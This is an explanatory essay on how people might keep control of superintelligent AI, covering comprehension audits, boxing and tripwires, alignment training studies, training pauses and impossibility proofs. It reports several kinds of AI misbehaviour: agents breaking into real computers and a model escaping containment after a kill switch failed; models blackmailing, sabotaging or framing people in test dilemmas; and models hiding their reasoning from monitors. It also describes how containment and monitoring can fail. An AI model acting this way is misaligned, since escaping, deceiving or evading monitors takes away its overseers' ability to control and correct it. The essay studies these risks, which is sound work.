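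It is harder to understand why the agents acted as they did. A model that breaks into a real computer may believe it is in a simulation, or it may suspect otherwise and carry on. The records of its work can look much the same in both cases. A laboratory can fix the network without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know in order to predict whether the model would attack a real target if it had a more plausible justification.

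The incidents therefore do not confirm the strict form of the 2014 warning. They are still a bad sign for human control, because the problems were easy to notice. An organisation that overlooks an open internet connection is unlikely to notice a subtle design flaw that its AI system has tried to hide. Both companies slowed some of their training after the incidents, which gives people more time to look for problems but does not ensure that they check the right things.

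### Making people explain the work

One response is to require people to show that they understand what AI has made for them. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts pick a piece of a laboratory's research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how it trains its models, and question the people responsible. The audit resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last 90 minutes. Staff get too little notice to study for it, and they may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

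The auditors would demand three levels of understanding:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The overall design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

Each important aspect must have at least one person on the team who can answer for it. For the lowest level, the team needs to know only as much as the rest of the industry, which currently knows little.

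A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the team's work, including internally, until the team shows it has fixed the problem. A department that fails repeatedly loses the authority to release anything and must withdraw its existing releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a poor result, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

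Auditors could not examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail and the auditors pick n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a laboratory has generally lost track of its work, but it would probably miss the one project in a thousand where an AI system had hidden something dangerous.

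A fictional example, which Claude Fable drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says it ignores any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where this happens. The program actually gives such a run the middle score for every test it never took, so a run that crashed could beat one that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails the audit.

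### Cost, competition and human limits

A first trial of comprehension audits would take little work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that two auditors could complete 22 audits in about three months, or 1,000 hours of combined work, and that the laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours helping them. No laboratory has tried this, so nobody knows whether two auditors would agree on a grade or whether the grades would predict anything useful.

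The estimate leaves out the largest cost, which is the time staff would need to pass the audits. They would have to spend far more time reading what AI has written for them, all year, even if no auditor ever came. The audits are meant to encourage this careful reading. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in a 1996 experiment that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But for an engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024, careful reading could use up much of the time that AI has saved.

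Competition discourages companies from waiting for their staff to understand each change, because a laboratory that waits will fall behind one that does not. Its managers will also be tempted to make the audit questions easier. Auditors may go along with this, because they depend on the laboratory for access and perhaps for money. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies have their own reasons to understand what they are building, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Neither agreement includes testing what the staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to make the audits compulsory, which would remove the disadvantage of waiting among companies under the same government but not between countries.

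Human ability may set a harder limit than cost or competition. The audits require the least understanding of the model's internals, which is where misalignment would lie. A team could explain every line of its training program and score highly, yet have no idea why the resulting model deceives people. Bodkin and colleagues accept this because every laboratory in the world would fail a stricter standard. They describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and do not expect them to make a model safe.

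The standard will also become harder to meet as AI systems invent their own training methods. A laboratory might have to abandon an effective method because nobody on its staff can explain it. Some researchers would rather remove people from the process and let AI systems check each other. Bodkin and colleagues oppose this until there is strong evidence that it is safe.

The auditors face the same limits as the people they question. They may use AI to learn a laboratory's code, but they must understand the code well enough to run the meeting themselves. If the AI system that wrote the code also explained it to the team, and a similar system explained it to the auditors, everyone in the room could agree on a clear, detailed account that is wrong.

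## Ways to keep control without full understanding

People often direct experts whose work they do not understand, so perhaps they could direct a superintelligence too. Politicians decided whether to build the atomic bomb, how much to spend on it and when to use it. President Franklin Roosevelt could not have checked the physics, and neither could Henry Stimson, the lawyer who oversaw the project as Secretary of War. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945.

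### Why leaders can direct human experts

Leaders can consult rival experts, look at an expert's past work, and punish fraud or treason in court. Most experts also share their leaders' basic interests and depend on them for money and equipment.

Roosevelt's advisers had reports from both British and American scientists that an atomic bomb was feasible. A government could similarly ask AI systems from several companies to check each other's designs. This works only while the systems are about equally capable and do not cooperate against their supervisors. Copies of one model are bad at checking each other because they tend to share the same faults. If one company's system becomes much more capable than the rest, the government will have no other expert good enough to check its designs.

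An AI system can build a track record much faster than a person. If it completes 10,000 tasks without betraying its users, we can be 95% confident that it betrays them in fewer than about three tasks in 10,000, provided the next task is like the earlier ones. But designing a powerful new weapon is different, because a misaligned system would have far more to gain from cheating. Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had an excellent record as a physicist. Companies also replace their models every few months, so much of the record may belong to an earlier model.

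Prison deters people because they value their freedom, but nobody knows what would deter a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves AI agents to research the market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors without supervision. If an agent deceives the investors, they can't sue it because it is not a legal person, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agent did by itself. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write and enforce laws, so a superintelligence might influence the rules meant to restrain it. Making developers pay for damage would still encourage them to be careful, but no company could cover the damage from a war or a pandemic.

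Shared interests matter most where the law cannot be enforced. Many of the atomic bomb's designers had fled Nazi Europe and feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. As that fear faded, some of them turned against the project. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The government ignored them, and it kept control because the Army had the bombs. A superintelligence would not automatically share even people's interest in food and clean air.

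The scientists also needed the government's uranium, factories and aircraft. AI systems similarly need people to keep their hardware running, and this is probably the best restraint on them at present. Better robots will weaken it, and so will people's dependence on the systems, because a government that needs an AI to run its power grid cannot credibly threaten to switch that AI off.

The atomic bomb project is therefore a fairly good precedent for today's systems, which still have rivals and need people, but a poor one for a system that no longer has rivals or needs people.

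### Refusing to build what nobody can explain

A government can refuse to build any design that its experts cannot explain. An official can apply this rule without knowing any physics, as long as someone tests whether the experts understand the design. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to do this.

People can also limit what a system can do. Bostrom described isolating it from the world ("boxing"), running it on inferior hardware or data ("stunting"), and setting triggers that shut it down when it does something suspicious ("tripwires"). None of these requires anyone to follow the system's reasoning, but they make it less useful. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested letting a system answer only yes or no. Twenty answers can convey only one of about a million possible messages, which gives the system little opportunity to manipulate people. But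 a one-megabyte design file would take eight million answers, so anyone who wants designs from the system has to allow it much more output.

Letting a confined AI talk freely brings back the risk of manipulation. In a series of games that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person, by text alone, to let him out. He won three of the five games. He never published the conversations, and the other players were not trained guards, so the games are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in. But they do show that some people who are sure they would refuse can be persuaded, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

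Controlling access to laboratories and factories is more reliable, because a system that designs a nerve agent still needs materials and equipment to make it. These controls work best when a weapon requires rare materials or a large plant that inspectors can see.

Competition makes refusal much harder to sustain. If ten developers could each build a dangerous design, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In reality, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A general who turns down a missile because nobody can explain it may later face the same missile in an enemy's hands. Fear of this can lead every country to build something they would all have preferred to ban.

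Refusal offers the least protection against software weapons, because a system that writes one may be able to use it before anyone can refuse. To prevent this, its operators would have to restrict its access to computers and the internet, which it needs for most of its useful work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted environment in September through a gap in its internet filter, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Limits on computing power would help stop rivals from training new models, but not from running a finished one, which was cheap in AISI's Zero Energy test.

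### Training a system to want what people want

If developers could give a system the same aims as the people it serves, those people could use its designs without understanding each one, as long as they had good reason to trust the system.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training of this kind carries over to situations it did not cover. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

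| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice training worked as well as the best training on similar temptations, using about 1/28 as much text. This is surprising because the model only advised someone else about a dilemma in training, but had to act in one of its own in the tests. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on similar temptations improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in that audit, so this kind of training could hide a problem that the test would otherwise have revealed.

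Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the right action. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when they skipped a step in which Claude rewrote advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, but that is still far too high for a system with access to weapons.

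Examples of good behaviour do not fully determine what a model will value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Two models trained on different documents could then learn different values from identical alignment training. Developers can use this to teach better values, but it also means they cannot tell from the examples alone which values a model has learned.

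AI systems can already help with some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, and an agent cannot improve a model's score for hidden disloyalty until somebody has found a way to measure it.

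Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less optimistic in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some training carries over well and some does not. Developers do not reliably know in advance which training will carry over.

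A model's intentions are also getting harder to check. Developers look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team has therefore moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding models and towards detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words. This might reveal that a model is disloyal even when nobody understands what it has designed, but people would need to understand something about the model's internals instead.

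The incidents of summer 2026 are further evidence that the training is unreliable, because they happened after Anthropic had improved it with methods like those Kutasov and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and partly to poor security. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

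Even perfect training would not prevent misuse, since a system that shared one government's aims could be terrible for everyone else. A loyal system could also make a mistake in a design that nobody else could check.

### Slowing down or stopping

People can stop a training run without knowing what the model has learned. OpenAI did so from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its research model escaped. It had already paused some of its most advanced training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

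OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new safeguards. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards help, but 11 days is too short to solve the deeper problem of why a model tries to escape.

OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI could decide this by observing the model's behaviour, without being able to explain that behaviour, but a model that hid its faults during testing would have passed.

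The obvious objection to such pauses is that competitors carry on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. Pauses also delay useful things such as new medicines. And if companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, progress may be faster than ever when it ends. Extending the pause to chips would reduce this last problem, but would be much harder to negotiate.

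Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI would rather keep training models but not release them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop altogether.

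Keeping a model internal prevents criminals and hostile governments from buying access to it, but Anthropic told Axios that this does not make the model safe. The model that escaped in September had never been released, and a model that helps write its company's code has more opportunities for sabotage than one that answers customers' questions. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find faults, and would give the company's managers abilities that nobody else has.

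In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement. A ban would avoid the problem of supervising designs that people can't understand, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert catastrophe.

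It is hard to decide where to stop, because developers improve AI step by step and nobody may know that a training run will produce a superintelligence until it has finished. A government could ban all training runs above a certain size, but better methods would gradually let developers do more with smaller ones, and a secret project would gain an enormous lead if everyone else obeyed the ban. Russell has argued that the proposal only asks for adequate safety measures before people build something so dangerous. That is a fair way to treat other technologies, but regulators can test a new drug on a few people first, and there may be no similarly small trial of a superintelligence.

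An international agreement could reduce the fear of losing a race. OpenAI has said it will advocate common international ways to decide when to slow or stop development, even if that slows its own models' progress. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as chair of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Sharing incident reports would help even rivals. But almost any government can agree that humans should stay in control, and a person who approves designs without understanding them might formally meet that requirement.

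The United States and China matter most. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Donald Trump agreed to share information on AI's dangers, but soon afterwards, according to Condon, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

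Sceptics doubt that either country could check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down, because counting data centres does not reveal what the chips inside are doing. Without such checks, each side may suspect the other of cheating, and the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect becomes more tempting. But neither government would benefit from losing control of its own AI, so they have a reason to cooperate even if they don't trust each other.

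### Whether control is mathematically impossible

A pause is more useful if researchers can eventually find a way to control a superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no complete solution can exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the limit behind Wentworth's counterexample: Turing proved that no method can always tell whether a program will stop. In outline, it goes like this:

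1. Suppose there were a procedure that could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and never gets that far if T runs forever.
4. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no such procedure.

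For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and launch a missile if it found one. Until November 2026, nobody could have proved that this program was harmless. The hypothesis has now been proved, so we know the search will never succeed. But even without the proof, people could have prevented a launch by keeping the program away from the missile.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in a way that excludes this solution. Under their definition, a strategy must block a program when it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. A guard that refused every program not proved harmless would block all the harmful ones, but also some harmless ones. The theorem shows that no guard can sort every possible program correctly, but it does not rule out this kind of cautious guard.

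A developer also does not have to deal with every possible program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. The CSER researchers answer that developers could build it not to do so, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary programs. They add that a system may still be far too complicated to predict in practice, which the theorem does not address.

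Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building systems from parts that are proven to have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that the whole system is guaranteed to have it. Developers can't test every input, since a message of just 125 eight-bit characters can take about 10^301 forms. But they can attach a judge that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works only if the system always finishes its answer. An agent that runs in a loop may never finish, so the researchers would also make it stop after a fixed number of steps.

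The judge would need an exact rule for what is acceptable, which again raises the difficulty of specifying harmlessness. It would also have to recognise harm in a sequence of outputs that each look innocent.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that can rewrite itself, and is safe now, will still be safe after its next change. Asking a second general system to supervise the first does not help, because the second would need a supervisor too. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a permanent guarantee of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

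This result, too, concerns a test that must work in every case. A developer could apply the same cautious rule and accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, though this would mean rejecting some safe improvements. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions are possible but says they sacrifice generality. A system restricted in this way might still be much better than people at physics or medicine, so it could be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense even if it is not fully general in his sense.

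Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate methods with an arbitrarily small chance of error. They point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war. So a safe superintelligence may well be mathematically possible. But the leading companies train enormous neural networks that nobody fully understands, instead of building systems from proven parts. They run these networks in loops with access to tools, and use them to help write their successors.
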